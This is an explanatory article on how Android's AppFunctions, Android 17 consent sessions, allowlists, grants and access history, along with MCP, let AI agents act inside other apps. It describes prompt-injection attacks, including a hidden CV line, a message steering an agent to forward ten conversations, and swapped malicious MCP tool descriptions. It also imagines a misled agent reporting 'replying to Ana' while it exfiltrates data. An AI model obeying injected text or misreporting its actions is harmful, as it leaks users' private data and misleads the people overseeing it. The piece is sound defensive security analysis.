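# Authorising AI agents to act in apps on a user's device: security, trust and abuse

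## How an agent acts inside another app, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions to fulfil a user's request. Unlike a chatbot that only writes answers, an agent that orders groceries or answers a message has to use other companies' apps, which hold the user's conversations, payment cards and contacts. Android, Windows and Apple's operating systems now let agents do this without the user tapping through each step. In February 2026, for example, Android Developers, Google's site for app makers, described how owners of a Samsung Galaxy S26 can ask Google's assistant Gemini for pictures of their cat from the Samsung Gallery app. The photos appear in Gemini, so the user doesn't need to open the gallery.

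The caller is the app that makes such a request, and it usually has an agent inside it. The target app is the one whose function runs or whose screen the agent operates. Most of the difficulty lies in what the operating system can find out about a caller before giving it access to a target app.

### Isolation, permissions and the identity of the caller

On a traditional desktop computer, a program inherits the powers of the person who runs it, so ransomware can encrypt all of someone's documents without breaking any security rule. Android instead gives each app its own user ID (UID), a number that older systems gave to human users, and runs each app in a separate process. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, then stops one app from reading another's data. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer,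 Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019) states that apps are "not considered to be fully authorized agents for user actions", using "agents" in the ordinary sense rather than to mean AI agents.

In their model, an action should happen only if the user, the platform and the developers of the apps involved all agree. When a user shares a photo, for example, the sending app offers it, the user picks a receiving app from a menu, the receiving app accepts it, and the platform makes sure that nothing else passes between the two apps. The system treats the user's tap on that menu as evidence that someone wanted this photo to go to this app.

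Android uses permissions to control access to sensitive data and hardware, such as location or the camera. It grants harmless permissions at installation and asks the user about sensitive ones while the app is in use. The user must grant riskier ones, such as reading all notifications, on the settings screen. Android reserves the most dangerous permissions for apps that the device maker preinstalled or that are signed with the right key.

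Android stores these decisions against the app's UID, so applying them correctly depends on having the right UID. Android Developers' *Binder*, the reference page for Android's channel between processes, lists a function that returns the UID of the process behind an incoming call. The operating system supplies this UID, so it reliably identifies the caller. Another function returns the "work source", the UID on whose behalf the caller is supposedly acting. The page warns that a caller can set the work source to any value, so Android cannot verify whom the call serves.

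A UID also means little until the developer's signature on the app ties it to a company. The signature prevents anyone else from shipping a doctored update. But Android accepts whatever signing key is used at the first installation, so the signature shows that the developer is the same as before, not that the developer is trustworthy.

### Two routes into an app

An agent can act in a target app through exposed functions, which are named actions with typed inputs and outputs that the app offers to callers. A calendar app might offer a "create event" function that takes a title, as text, and a start time, as a date. The agent fills in these inputs, and the operating system passes the call to the app. The agent can instead use screen automation, operating the app's ordinary interface by reading the screen and simulating taps and typing.

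Google is building support for both exposed functions and screen automation. Exposed functions give developers more control, but someone has to write them for each app, while screen automation works on apps whose developers have done nothing to support it. The two methods differ greatly in security. With exposed functions, the target app's developer chooses what to expose, and the system can identify which function a caller used. With screen automation, a caller can do nearly everything the user could, and a simulated tap carries no label to show that it means "pay". Mayrhofer and colleagues list reading other apps' screens and injecting input into them among the threats that Android has to stop, so screen automation gives a few chosen callers powers that the platform otherwise treats as attacks.

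The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is similar to exposed functions. It is an open standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by other software, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024. A program that offers tools, called a server, publishes their names, descriptions and inputs. The AI model picks a tool, and the client software on the agent's side sends the call. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes MCP as the de facto standard for connecting AI services. The MCP project reported in July that developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the version released that month, every request carries the client's identity, but in the project's own example this is only a name that the client writes into the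 request, and the kernel does not verify it. A server that requires proof of identity needs a separate authorisation step, which the new version tightened. The NSA had found in May that this step was optional and that many implementations had no authentication at all.

### One request, step by step

Suppose Ana messages the user to propose dinner on Thursday at eight, and the user tells an agent, "add the dinner in Ana's message to my calendar and tell her I am coming". Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions*, which documents Android's system for exposing app functions, gives a similar example in which the agent finds a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list. If the user's messaging and calendar apps both expose suitable functions, the agent can handle the dinner request as follows.

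| Step | App | Read or write | What the system can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find Ana's message | Messaging | Read | Which app called, and that it holds the permission | That this is the right Ana and the right message |
| Work out the day, time and place | None; this happens inside the caller | Neither | Nothing | That "Thursday" means this week |
| Look for a clash | Calendar | Read | Which app called, and that it holds the permission | That the request needed this at all |
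| Create the event | Calendar | Write | The same, and that the start time is a valid date | That Ana proposed that date |
| Reply to Ana | Messaging | Write | The same, and that the recipient and text have the right form | That the user wanted these words to go to this person |

At each call, the system can establish which app is calling but not whether the user wanted the action. The user's request went to the calling app, and the calendar and messaging apps never received it. The caller could forward the request, but this would only be another claim by the caller, as reliable as the work source. In the photo example, the user's tap both gave the command and proved that the user wanted the action. When the agent acts in the user's place, that proof is missing.

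Some steps are also harder to undo than others. The user can delete a wrong calendar entry, but a wrong reply leaves the phone, and Ana may have bought the fish by the time anyone notices.

One remedy is to ask the user before each action. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification told makers of agents to obtain explicit consent before any tool runs, although the protocol cannot enforce this. Mayrhofer and colleagues warn that users stop paying attention to prompts if they get a yes/no prompt for every action, and even this small request involves four calls. Asking once, before the reply is sent, would probably catch most of what matters here, but someone still has to decide in advance which steps need the user's approval.

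Screen automation makes an agent's actions harder to check. The agent opens the conversation and reads whatever is displayed, including messages unrelated to its task. The system can detect taps and keystrokes in the messaging app, but there is no "send reply" function to which it can apply a rule.

### Four sources of harm

A malicious caller is an app built to abuse other apps, such as a torch app that requests Ana's messages. Android lets users install apps from any source, so its designers assume that some will be hostile. Isolation and permissions handle this case best because what matters is which app is calling, and the system can check that.

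An honest caller can also do harm when somebody misleads it. Prompt injection is text in a message, file or web page that an agent should treat as data but follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. David C attributes the weakness to how language models work. They predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no internal distinction between commands and content.

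The attack works only if the attacker can put text where the agent will read it and the agent has powers the attacker lacks. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog borrows the developer Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination that makes data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of sending data out. The dinner request involves all three, because the agent reads private conversations, anyone with the user's number can write into them, and the job ends with an outgoing message. The post points out that the risk from any one function depends on what else the agent can reach in the same session.

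An agent can also make mistakes when no attacker is involved, such as picking the wrong Ana or the wrong Thursday. According to the NSA guidance, agents can interpret the same request differently depending on what came before. One might link a travel question to an old email about holiday plans, while another treats it as new. The operating system cannot tell such a mistake from a success, because in both cases the right app made a well-formed call with the right permission.

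A target app can also cause harm by misdescribing its functions, because an agent chooses functions by reading descriptions that the app's developer wrote. For example, MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, but a dishonest server can apply that label to a tool that deletes files. The standard therefore defines these labels as hints, which clients should distrust unless they trust the server. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked what use a client could make of a flag it cannot trust. The resulting compromise leaves each client to decide that for itself.

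False tool descriptions can do damage beyond the app that carries them. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which researchers connected one agent to a trusted WhatsApp tool and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions steered the agent into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and replaced it later, so a user who read everything when installing it would have found nothing wrong.

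### The confused deputy

Engineers encountered the core of this problem long before language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in the directory where it kept usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing file because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

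Every check in the story worked. The compiler had authority from both its own licence and the user who ran it, but it could not specify which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which they did not have.

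The problem also occurs on phones, when an app with a permission performs a privileged task for an app without it. Felt, Wang and colleagues called this permission re-delegation in their 2011 paper *Permission Re-Delegation*. They examined 872 Android apps and found that 320 (37%) held notable permissions and had an unprotected entry point open to other apps, which made them potentially vulnerable. To show real harm, the researchers built working attacks on 5 of the 16 system apps that came with Android 2.2, using 15 vulnerabilities. For instance, any app could send the Settings app a message to switch Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or location tracking on or off.

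Their defence was to lower an app's privileges once it receives a message from a less privileged one. This works because the requester is an installed app, with a UID and a list of permissions that the system can compare. With prompt injection, the requester is a piece of text, which has no UID. David C reports a similar rule for AI systems, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule is attractive, but applied strictly it would block the dinner request. Ana has no right to write in the user's calendar, so an agent that had read her message would have none either.

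This is why David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but they may never entirely eliminate the confusion in a model, so he advises using ordinary code to limit what the agent can do once it is confused.

### What to ask of each design

Platforms differ on five questions. One is who may call. A platform's maker or a device's administrator can keep an allowlist of the callers that the platform admits, which keeps out malicious callers and potentially competitors too. A related question is whether the platform, the target app's developer or the user decides in each case. A user can give a grant, which is a stored permission for a particular caller to reach a particular target app, or session consent, which lasts for one task or conversation.

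The scope of a permission matters as much as who gives it. Permission to use a messaging app, for example, covers far more than permission to reply to Ana once. The NSA describes how users of GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave an agent's tools blanket access, which let compromised tools copy material from private projects into public ones.

A messaging app that can distinguish an agent's call from its user's own tap could show its own confirmation or refuse the call. If the app receives only taps, it may not be able to detect that an agent is acting.

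The last thing that can go wrong is the record of what the agent did. If Ana receives a strange reply, the user will want to know what the agent read just before sending it, but the NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no log or only minimal data. Even a full log may be misleading. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued joint guidance on AI agents in May with partner agencies in four other countries. TechInformed reported the guidance's warning that in confused deputy cases, the audit log may look legitimate because the action runs under the agent's trusted identity.

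## How Android decides which agents may call an app's functions

Android's AppFunctions system lets agents call functions in other apps. Google introduced it with Android 16 in 2025. InfoQ's *Google Unveils AppFunctions to Connect AI Agents and Android Apps* (2026) describes it as the foundation of an "agent-first" Android, in which apps supply functions that users reach through an assistant.

To add Thursday's dinner with Ana to the calendar, an agent sends a request to Android, which decides whether to pass it to the calendar app. The agent never connects to the app directly.

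### From declaration to answer

The calendar's developer starts by writing a function that creates an event and marking it as available to agents. Google's Jetpack library, add-on code that developers build into their apps, then generates a file listing each function with its inputs and output. The operating system indexes this file, according to Android Developers. The developer's code comments can serve as the descriptions that an agent reads, and the app can add general instructions for combining its functions.

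The fullest account of what happens next is aospbooks' *AI, AppFunctions, and Computer Control*, a chapter of an unofficial book that explains Android's source code. It needs checking against Google's material. For example, it dates Android 16 to 2024, but Google's *Class android.Manifest.permission* (2025) shows that the AppFunctions permission was added in the first Android 16 beta, in January 2025. The chapter also predates the changes Google made during 2026.

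According to aospbooks, Android updates its index when the phone starts and whenever someone installs or updates an app. It stores the descriptions in AppSearch, the phone's local search database. It keeps a separate record of whether each function is switched on, because that can change while the app is running.

The caller searches the index for a suitable function. Only valid agents can browse other apps' entries, a restriction that MingWei (2025), a Google engineer, added to the source code in *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission*. Google warns in *AppFunctionManager*, its reference page for the calls that agents make, that an app update can change a function's description between the search and the call. Agents can subscribe to notices of such changes.

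Once the agent has chosen "create event", the caller sends the system server a request that names the calendar app, the function and the inputs. The system server is the privileged process that runs most of Android's core services. It makes its checks, wakes the calendar app if necessary, delivers the request and returns the app's response to the caller. The system server ignores a second response from a faulty app and cancels the call if the caller crashes.

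An answer can include links to files, such as photos, along with permission to open them. Google's summary of the Jetpack library, *androidx.appfunctions*, calls this permission temporary, but according to aospbooks it typically lasts until the phone restarts, and many phones go weeks without restarting. A caller that fetched one photo could therefore still open it long after the user has forgotten the request.

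### Four checks before the call goes through

The system server first has to establish who is calling. The request includes the caller's package name, such as "com.example.assistant", but code in the caller's own process supplies that name. The system server therefore reads the caller's UID from Binder and validates the package name.

Android also applies the policy set by the phone's administrator. An employer can turn app functions off completely or only between the work and personal sides of a phone, according to a copy of Android's source code kept by e Foundation, which makes the Android variant /e/OS. The request then has to pass four checks.

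| Check | What the system looks up | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Whether the caller holds EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS or its system variant | Android and the device maker |
| Allowlist | Whether the caller is on the list of admitted agents | Whoever manages the phone's server-side settings |
| Grant | The stored decision for this caller and this target app | System defaults, the user or a developer's tools |
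| Enabled state | Whether the function is switched on | The target app |

An app does not need the permission to call its own functions, so a developer can build an assistant into a calendar app without anyone's approval. An agent that calls another app's functions first needs the permission, and Google has changed its position several times on who should hold it.

Fahrezi's *Add AppFunctions related permissions* created two permissions, one for preinstalled apps acting as the phone's assistant and another, labelled "trusted", for Android's own intelligence features. Target apps could not opt out of being called by these features. Adesina's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission* then opened the first permission to any privileged system app, not just the assistant. The device maker installs privileged system apps with special rights, so an assistant downloaded from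 a store could not qualify.

MingWei's *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* changed the design considerably. It made the permission "normal", the harmless kind that Android grants at installation, so that access depended in practice on the allowlist and the user's approval. The code kept both versions, with a switch to choose between them. The copy at e Foundation also contains a change that undoes this redesign and another, apparently later, that restores it.

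A downloaded rival assistant fails at the first check if the permission is privileged, but it can pass once someone adds it to the allowlist if the permission is normal. At the end of November 2026, Android Developers still described the permission as privileged and reserved for authorised system assistants, so developers of independent agents cannot count on it being normal.

The system variant, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS_SYSTEM, also lets its holder call other apps' functions. It seems to replace the old "trusted" permission, though Google's reference pages mention it without explaining who gets it.

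### Name, certificate and allowlist

According to aospbooks, the allowlist combines entries from three places. Android's code contains one fixed entry, for the command shell that developers use to control a phone from a computer. A second set comes from a server-side setting, and a third from a setting on the phone that developers can change for testing. *Add machine_learning/allowlisted_app_functions_agents to WritableFlags* (Liao, 2025) confirms that Android uses the server-side setting to determine which agents are valid.

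An allowlist entry can pair a package name with a signing certificate, because a name alone doesn't prove who built the app. Anyone can build an app called "com.example.assistant", sign it with their own key, and install it on a phone that doesn't already have the real one. If the entry includes the real developer's certificate, the impostor fails the check because it can't sign with that developer's key.

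The phone reloads the list whenever the server-side setting changes, so changing that setting can admit a new agent or cut off a dangerous one on phones already in use, without a system update. Users cannot overrule the list. Android classes any agent not on it as "unrequestable", which means the agent cannot ask the user for access.

### The grant for one caller and one target

An agent that passes these checks still needs to be granted access to the particular app. *Add app function access internal service* (Myren, 2025) added the part of Android that stores these grants. Each grant covers one caller and one target app, so an agent with access to the calendar doesn't automatically have access to messages. The code at e Foundation connects this store to the component that validates callers, which supports the order of checks described in aospbooks.

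The code at e Foundation shows that a caller can request access to a target app by opening a system screen, and that it receives a result indicating whether the request succeeded. The caller cannot change the grant itself, because that requires a separate permission, which Myren reserved for the system's own signed apps and its installer.

Android stores each decision as a single number made up of five flags:

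- 1: the system granted access in advance
- 2: something else granted access, such as a developer's command
- 4: something else denied access, or the caller gave it up
- 8: the user granted access
- 16: the user denied access

Each flag has its own binary digit, so every combination adds up to a different number. When someone changes a decision, the change carries a mask, which marks the digits it may overwrite. The mask for the user's two flags is 24, and the mask for the two "other" flags is 6, the one that the grant and revoke commands use in the code at e Foundation. With ordinary mask arithmetic, the grant between Gemini and a calendar app could develop like this:

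| Event | Mask | Stored number | Flags set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android allows access by default | None | 1 | Granted in advance |
| The user blocks Gemini | 24 | 17 | Granted in advance, user denied |
| The user allows it again | 24 | 9 | Granted in advance, user granted |
| A developer's command revokes access | 6 | 13 | Granted in advance, user granted, other denied |

The user's second decision replaces the first but does not remove the system's original grant. Several flags can therefore conflict, and Android needs a rule for which one applies.

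For 17, the user's choice takes priority, because Google states that users can restrict or block access that the system gave by default. The result for 13 is less clear, because Myren's definitions do not rank a user's approval against a denial from elsewhere. The sizes of 8 and 4 don't show which one prevails, since they only mark positions in a binary number.

The flow chart in aospbooks is wrong about simpler cases, so it is not a reliable guide to what happens at 13. It checks whether the user granted access, then whether the system granted it in advance, and refuses the call if neither is true. It omits the denial flags, so Gemini could still use the calendar at 17, after the user had blocked it. A pair with only flag 2 would be refused, even though that flag means that access was granted.

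Most users will never send a developer's command to their phone, but flag 4 also records that a caller gave up its own access. An older approval from the user should not restore that access, so it would be safer to let any denial override an approval.

### Switching functions on and off

The target app controls the last check, because it can disable its own functions. A calendar app, for instance, can disable its "create event" function while the user is signed out and enable it again later. While the function is disabled, no caller can use it, whatever grants the caller holds.

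Android 17 added functions that exist only while the target app is in a particular state. Google's *android.app.appfunctions*, the reference page for the system underneath the Jetpack library, gives the example of a notes app that lets an agent read the note on screen. When the user leaves that screen, the app withdraws the function. This limits the agent to something the user has recently opened, unlike a permanent "search all notes" function.

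### What the target app learns about its caller

To deliver a request, the system server binds (opens a connection) to a service inside the target app. Only the system may do this. The developer must protect the service with a permission that other apps cannot get, and Google's code checks for that permission again when the call arrives. Without this protection, a hostile app could connect to the calendar directly and skip all four checks. Felt and colleagues found such unprotected entry points in their 2011 study of Android apps.

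The system server connects under its own identity, not the agent's. Mak's *Use the system server identity before binding the service* corrected an early version that got this wrong. Google's tests had missed the mistake because they only covered apps calling their own functions, and AppFunctions exists to let one app call another's.

As a result, a target app that looks up its caller in the usual way finds only the system. It can learn which agent is calling only if the system passes that information along. In Android 16 the system supplied the caller's package name and signing information, as the code at e Foundation shows. Google's *AppFunctionContext*, a reference page for the first version of the Jetpack library, told developers they could use the name to validate the caller. A bank's app, for example, could have accepted one assistant and refused the rest.

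From Android 17, Google no longer lets the target app identify its caller, and the app receives an empty name and unknown signing information instead. Google's *appfunctions* (2026), the library's release notes, records the removal of AppFunctionContext in September 2026. Google says it made the change so that functions behave the same for all callers and users get a predictable experience. The change also makes it harder for an app to favour one company's assistant over another's, which may matter more as assistants from different companies gain access.

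However, this weakens security. A bank can no longer keep its own, stricter allowlist. Its app also can't record which assistant requested a payment, so anyone investigating a strange payment would have to rely on Android's own access history. An app can limit only the total number of requests from all callers, not how often each agent calls.

The target app can still distinguish an AppFunctions request from a tap on its screen. It can refuse the request, and the Jetpack library includes standard errors for unsupported actions, missing permissions and too many requests. It could also show its own confirmation before a serious action. But it has to treat every outside caller as equally trustworthy.

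### Limits on individual functions

The grant covers the whole target app. Android checks it using the caller, the target and the user profile each belongs to, but not the function being called. An agent with access to a messaging app can therefore search the user's conversations and send replies, if the app exposes both functions to agents.

Google added a limit for individual functions in Android version 37.2, whose interface it published in August 2026, according to Google's *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026). The target app's developer can now give each function one of three access levels, which Google's *AppFunctionMetadata* defines as follows:

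- "self": only the app itself may call the function
- "system": callers with the system permission may also call it
- "androidTrusted": any caller that Android has certified and that holds the ordinary permission may call it too

A developer who worries about agents sending messages could leave "search" at the widest level and restrict "send" to "system". That would stop a misled assistant with only the ordinary permission from replying to Ana or anyone else, but it would also stop every assistant with only that permission from sending replies that users want.

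These levels sort callers into broad classes, so a developer cannot let one assistant only search messages and another both search and send them. Users cannot change the levels either, because they are part of the file that ships with the app. If the developer doesn't set a level, a function gets the widest one. The Jetpack library added support for setting levels on 7 October 2026, so many apps will probably keep the default for some time.

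Developers can also limit a function by restricting the values that its text and number inputs accept, which has been possible since August 2025. An October 2025 update made the library check data against those restrictions. A shopping app might accept only a few fixed quantities, for example, which would prevent an agent from ordering 400 lemons. The restrictions apply regardless of who calls the function or why, so they work against both mistakes and attacks.

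On 2 December 2026 Google also released a test version of "behaviour hints", which developers can attach to functions. Google calls these hints advisory, so a caller can ignore them, just as it can ignore the read-only labels in MCP.

### A valid call from a misled agent

None of the four checks detects prompt injection. A thief who has Ana's phone could send a message that leads the agent to forward the user's last ten conversations. That request would have the same caller, permission, certificate and grant as the harmless reply about dinner, and it would use the same enabled "send" function.

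A signing certificate shows who published the caller. The agent inside chooses its actions later, from text that the publisher has never seen.

The allowlist is still worth having. It keeps out apps such as a torch app that tries to read messages, and it leaves a short list of known companies that Google can contact or remove when something goes wrong. But it also concentrates access in a few assistants that can each reach many apps, so an attacker who cannot get an app onto the list has good reason to try to mislead an assistant already on it.

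The allowlist also applies only to callers, so it does not stop a target app from misdescribing its functions. Since August 2025 the Jetpack library has supported separate descriptions for language models and users. A model may need details that would not interest a user, but an app could also give the user a harmless description and the agent a very different one.

### Who could call in late 2026

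Gemini was the first agent to use the system publicly. Thurrott's *Google Outlines How AI Agents Will Interact with Android Apps* reported that Gemini could work with calendar, notes and tasks apps through AppFunctions on Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones. In May 2026, Android Developers described Gemini's integration as a private preview with trusted testers, and only a limited number of apps and system agents had access to the whole process.

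By the end of November, developers could apply for a preview programme to connect their apps to Gemini. A developer in the programme registers the app with Google and uploads it for testing. Until the connected app is published, only testers the developer has listed can use it with Gemini, and only in the exact version the developer submitted. So for Gemini, Google controls both which target apps take part and which agent calls them.

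Google declared the Jetpack library stable on 18 November 2026 but still labelled the underlying Android feature a beta or experimental preview. A stable library lets developers add functions to their apps without expecting Google to keep changing the code they rely on, but it does not give them an agent that can call those functions. An independent assistant built that month could call functions in its own app, but could not add a dinner to the user's calendar in another company's app, even if the user and the calendar's developer both wanted it to.

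## What Android 17 asks and shows the user

Google decides which agents may call functions in other apps. Version 37.2 of Android's programming interface gives users more control over which apps those agents can reach. It adds consent that lasts for one task and settings screens for longer-lasting access. This version is part of Android 17 QPR2, the second quarterly update to Android 17, which Google released in stable form on 10 November 2026 (Bonggolto, *Android 17 QPR2 is here*, 2026). Google has also promised to show users what an agent is doing and what it did earlier, but that part was less finished.

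### One consent for a whole task

Android calls the period that a consent covers an app interaction session. In Android Developers' *AppInteractionSession*, Google suggests opening a session when a user starts asking an agent to do something, and keeping all the related actions inside it. For the dinner with Ana, it would work like this:

1. The caller asks Android for a session and lists the target apps, here messaging and calendar.
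2. If Android needs the user's consent, it gives the caller a way to open a consent screen, and the caller opens it.
3. Once the session exists, the caller attaches it to each function call. The agent can search the messages, check the calendar, create the event and reply to Ana without asking again.
4. The caller closes the session when the task is over. If it doesn't, Android closes the session at a maximum lifetime and notifies the caller.

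Android Developers' *AppInteractionManager* describes the second step, a consent screen, as one that a session may, but does not always, require. A refusal probably reaches the caller as an error, since Android Developers' *API Diff Specification* (2026) lists a new error for denied interactions.

The agent makes four calls here, and the user answers at most one question. How well this protects the user depends partly on the maximum session lifetime, because a caller that never closes its sessions keeps its access until that limit. Google gives no figure for the limit, and ten minutes would protect the user better than a day. Google's listed reasons for a session ending are that the caller closed it, that it timed out, and "unknown", with no separate reason for a user withdrawing permission.

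The consent is also as broad as a stored grant, because a caller requesting a session specifies apps rather than individual functions (Android Developers, *AppInteractionSession.CreateParams.Builder*). The time limit does little against prompt injection, because the agent reads the malicious message during the session, when it already has the user's consent.

According to Android Developers' *AppInteractionSession.UpdateParams*, a caller can also ask to add target apps to a session that is already open. This helps when an agent finds partway through a task that it needs the maps app to locate a restaurant. But by then the agent has read other people's text, which may have prompted the request, so the user's approval matters more for an addition than for the original list.

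### "Always allow" as the default

For now, Android won't ask the user about many calls. Google has added a property that developers can set in an app's manifest, the file that describes the app to Android. Setting it to "true" declares that the app supports "runtime user control", meaning the user decides about access while using the phone. If the property is false or missing, Android gives the caller "always allow" access by default. Google says users can still restrict or block that access in settings.

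Google's wording leaves some doubt about which app has to make the declaration. It refers to "the app" and "the caller" as if they were different, which suggests the target app makes it. But it also describes support for user control "when invoking app functions", which is what the caller does. The caller also has to open the consent screen, so an agent built before sessions existed can't request consent. If the property belongs to callers, a calendar app's developer can't use it to make agents request consent first.

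Suppose the target app's developer controls whether Android asks the user, and a calendar's developer exposed a few functions in 2025 and has not changed them since. Any agent that passes Google's allowlist and permission checks can then use the calendar indefinitely without the user seeing a prompt. Each function also defaults to its widest access level, so the agent can use everything the calendar offers to agents. The user finds out only by looking in settings. For Android to ask the user, the developer has to publish an update with one extra line.

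If the property belongs to callers instead, the user gets the same result whenever the agent's developer has done nothing. An app that exposes no functions is unaffected either way, though an agent might still operate it through its screen.

Compatibility is a reasonable motive for this default. Android Developers' *Release notes* (2026) describe QPR2 as an incremental update with no planned changes in behaviour. Agents can still call functions the older way, without a session, and those that do would stop working if Android began requiring consent. But Android could also have preserved compatibility by asking the user once, at the first call, and storing the answer. Instead, the system treats users as having agreed to app functions, even if they have never heard of them.

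Google says a future Android release will ignore the property, but it gives no date and does not specify what will replace the default. Since the property exists for apps that have not yet moved to runtime user control, every app will most likely have to adopt that control.

### Finding and changing an agent's access

Android Developers lists four settings screens for agents' access to apps. One shows all the agents, another shows the apps that a given agent can reach, and a third shows the agents that can reach a given app. The fourth covers one agent's access to one app, such as Gemini's access to the calendar.

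The view by target app is probably the most useful to someone worried about their messages, because it shows which agents have access to their messaging app. It could also help developers. Android 17 no longer shows a messaging app which agent is calling it, but the app could perhaps offer a button that opens this screen for the user.

Before the stable release, Mehta and AssembleDebug found a related new page called "Agents" in the privacy controls under "Security & privacy" (*Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, 2026). Its description said it listed "agents that can access info or take actions within apps". The list was empty, and the page showed a suggestion to install an agent.

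Android Authority's *I downloaded Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4* (2026) reported the same empty page on a Pixel 10 Pro two days later. The reviewer expected the page to offer permissions for each agent and hoped users could block an AI tool from accessing banking apps' notifications, but could not test this because no agents were listed. Pixel phones come with Gemini, so the empty list suggests Google had not yet connected its own assistant to the page.

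The stable release in November brought the version 37.2 interface, including sessions and the default rule. It is less clear what ordinary users saw. HelenTech's *Google、Android 17 QPR2 を Pixel 向けに配信* (2026) mentions new colour options, status bar settings, voice broadcasting and stronger protection against scam calls, but not the Agents page. Those are only highlights from the release notes, so the omission is weak evidence that the page was missing from the release. However, the only published descriptions of the page come from the beta.

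### Android Halo

An agent may work for several minutes while the user does something else. Google plans to address this with Android Halo, a spot in the status bar at the top of the screen. Sameer Samat, who runs Android at Google, described it as a place where "Gemini or other agents" can report progress and ask for input (Sharma, 2026, *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work*). Mehta and AssembleDebug compare it to the existing camera and microphone indicators.

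Comparing Halo to the camera indicator makes it sound more reliable than Samat's description suggests. The system turns on the camera indicator whenever an app uses the camera, whether or not the app discloses this. Samat describes something closer to a notification, in which the agent chooses what to report. A misled agent could report "replying to Ana" while it forwards ten conversations. For security, the valuable part would be a signal that Android itself triggers whenever an agent calls another app, and Google has not made clear whether Halo will include one.

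TuttoAndroid's *Google potrebbe essere già al lavoro per risolvere una criticità* (2026) reported in July that Google was developing a setting to turn off the Halo icon, which would otherwise always sit in the status bar. If the setting also hides the icon while an agent is working, users who only wanted a tidier status bar will lose the warning.

Google had not released Halo by the end of August and was still promising it for "later this year". It separately promises a live view and a chip that the user can't dismiss for Gemini's screen automation.

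### What the access history records

The Privacy Dashboard is the settings page that shows which apps have used sensitive permissions. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* says the dashboard will soon list the assistants active in the last 24 hours and the apps they used. Mehta and AssembleDebug found no sign of this list in the August beta.

The database behind such a page is older. Liao, in *Merge "Add AppFunctionAccessDatabaseHelper" into main*, added it to Android's source code in 2025. If Ana received a strange reply, the user could learn the following from it:

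| Question | What the 2025 database holds |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | The caller's package name |
| In which app? | The target app's package name |
| When, and for how long? | The time of the call and its duration in milliseconds |
| What set it off? | A user's request, a scheduled task or something else, if the caller supplied this |
| Which conversation did it come from? | A link to the original request and a label that groups related calls, if the caller supplied them |
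| Which function ran? | Nothing |
| What were the inputs and the result? | Nothing |

So a user could not reconstruct what happened from this history alone. The entries for Gemini searching for Ana's message and sending her a reply would differ only in their times and durations. Four calls to arrange a dinner would appear as two entries for the messaging app and two for the calendar.

The recorded reason for an action is weaker evidence than the rest of the history because the caller supplies it. It can mislead even when the caller is honest. If the user asks for something harmless and a message in the inbox then diverts the agent to another purpose, the history would still record, correctly, that the action began with a user's request. The link to the original conversation would help more, provided that the agent's own app shows each step there.

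Android Developers' *AppInteractionAttribution* shows that the public interface of Android 17 kept the reason and the link. It has no label for grouping calls, but sessions may now group them. The reference page for the history, Android Developers' *AppInteractionContract*, lists no columns, but it mentions a list of packages to group together as "Device assistance". If the dashboard used that grouping, the user might see one heading for several system apps and not know which one had acted. Google has published the source code of QPR2, according to Android Developers' *Android 17 QPR2 is live in AOSP*, so outsiders can check whether the released database stores more than the 2025 version.

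Timing also limits the history. According to MingWei's *Record AppFunction access after execution*, Android writes an entry after a function has finished, and a daily clean-up deletes entries older than 30 days. Calls that Android refused therefore probably leave no entry, although a series of refused attempts to reach a banking app would be a good warning. If the dashboard covers only 24 hours, a user who hears about the odd reply two days later won't find it there, even though the record is still on the phone.

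Other apps can't read the history. Liao's code change, *Add AppFunctionAccessHistoryProvider*, requires the permission for managing agents' access, which Android reserves for its own components. A bank investigating a disputed payment would have to ask the customer to read out what the settings show.

However, the target app must have the missing facts, namely which function ran and with what inputs, although it doesn't have the caller's identity. If the messaging app kept its own log, the user could match its entry for a "send" at 19:02:11 with Android's entry for a call from Gemini at the same second, and so answer most of the questions in the table. A sent message is already recorded in the conversation, but a search leaves no such trace unless the developer logs it.

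The August beta also introduced a different log, which is easy to confuse with this one. *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone* (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes a setting that records data leaving Private Compute Core, the isolated part of Android that runs features such as Live Caption. Users can download the log, and the detailed version contains raw data for up to 12 hours. The log covers Android's own AI features, not an agent's calls to other apps.

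### Whether anyone reads the prompts

Sessions rely on the user thinking about the question on the consent screen, but the classic evidence on whether users do this is discouraging. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At that time, Android displayed an app's permissions once, before installation. In each group, only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Just 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

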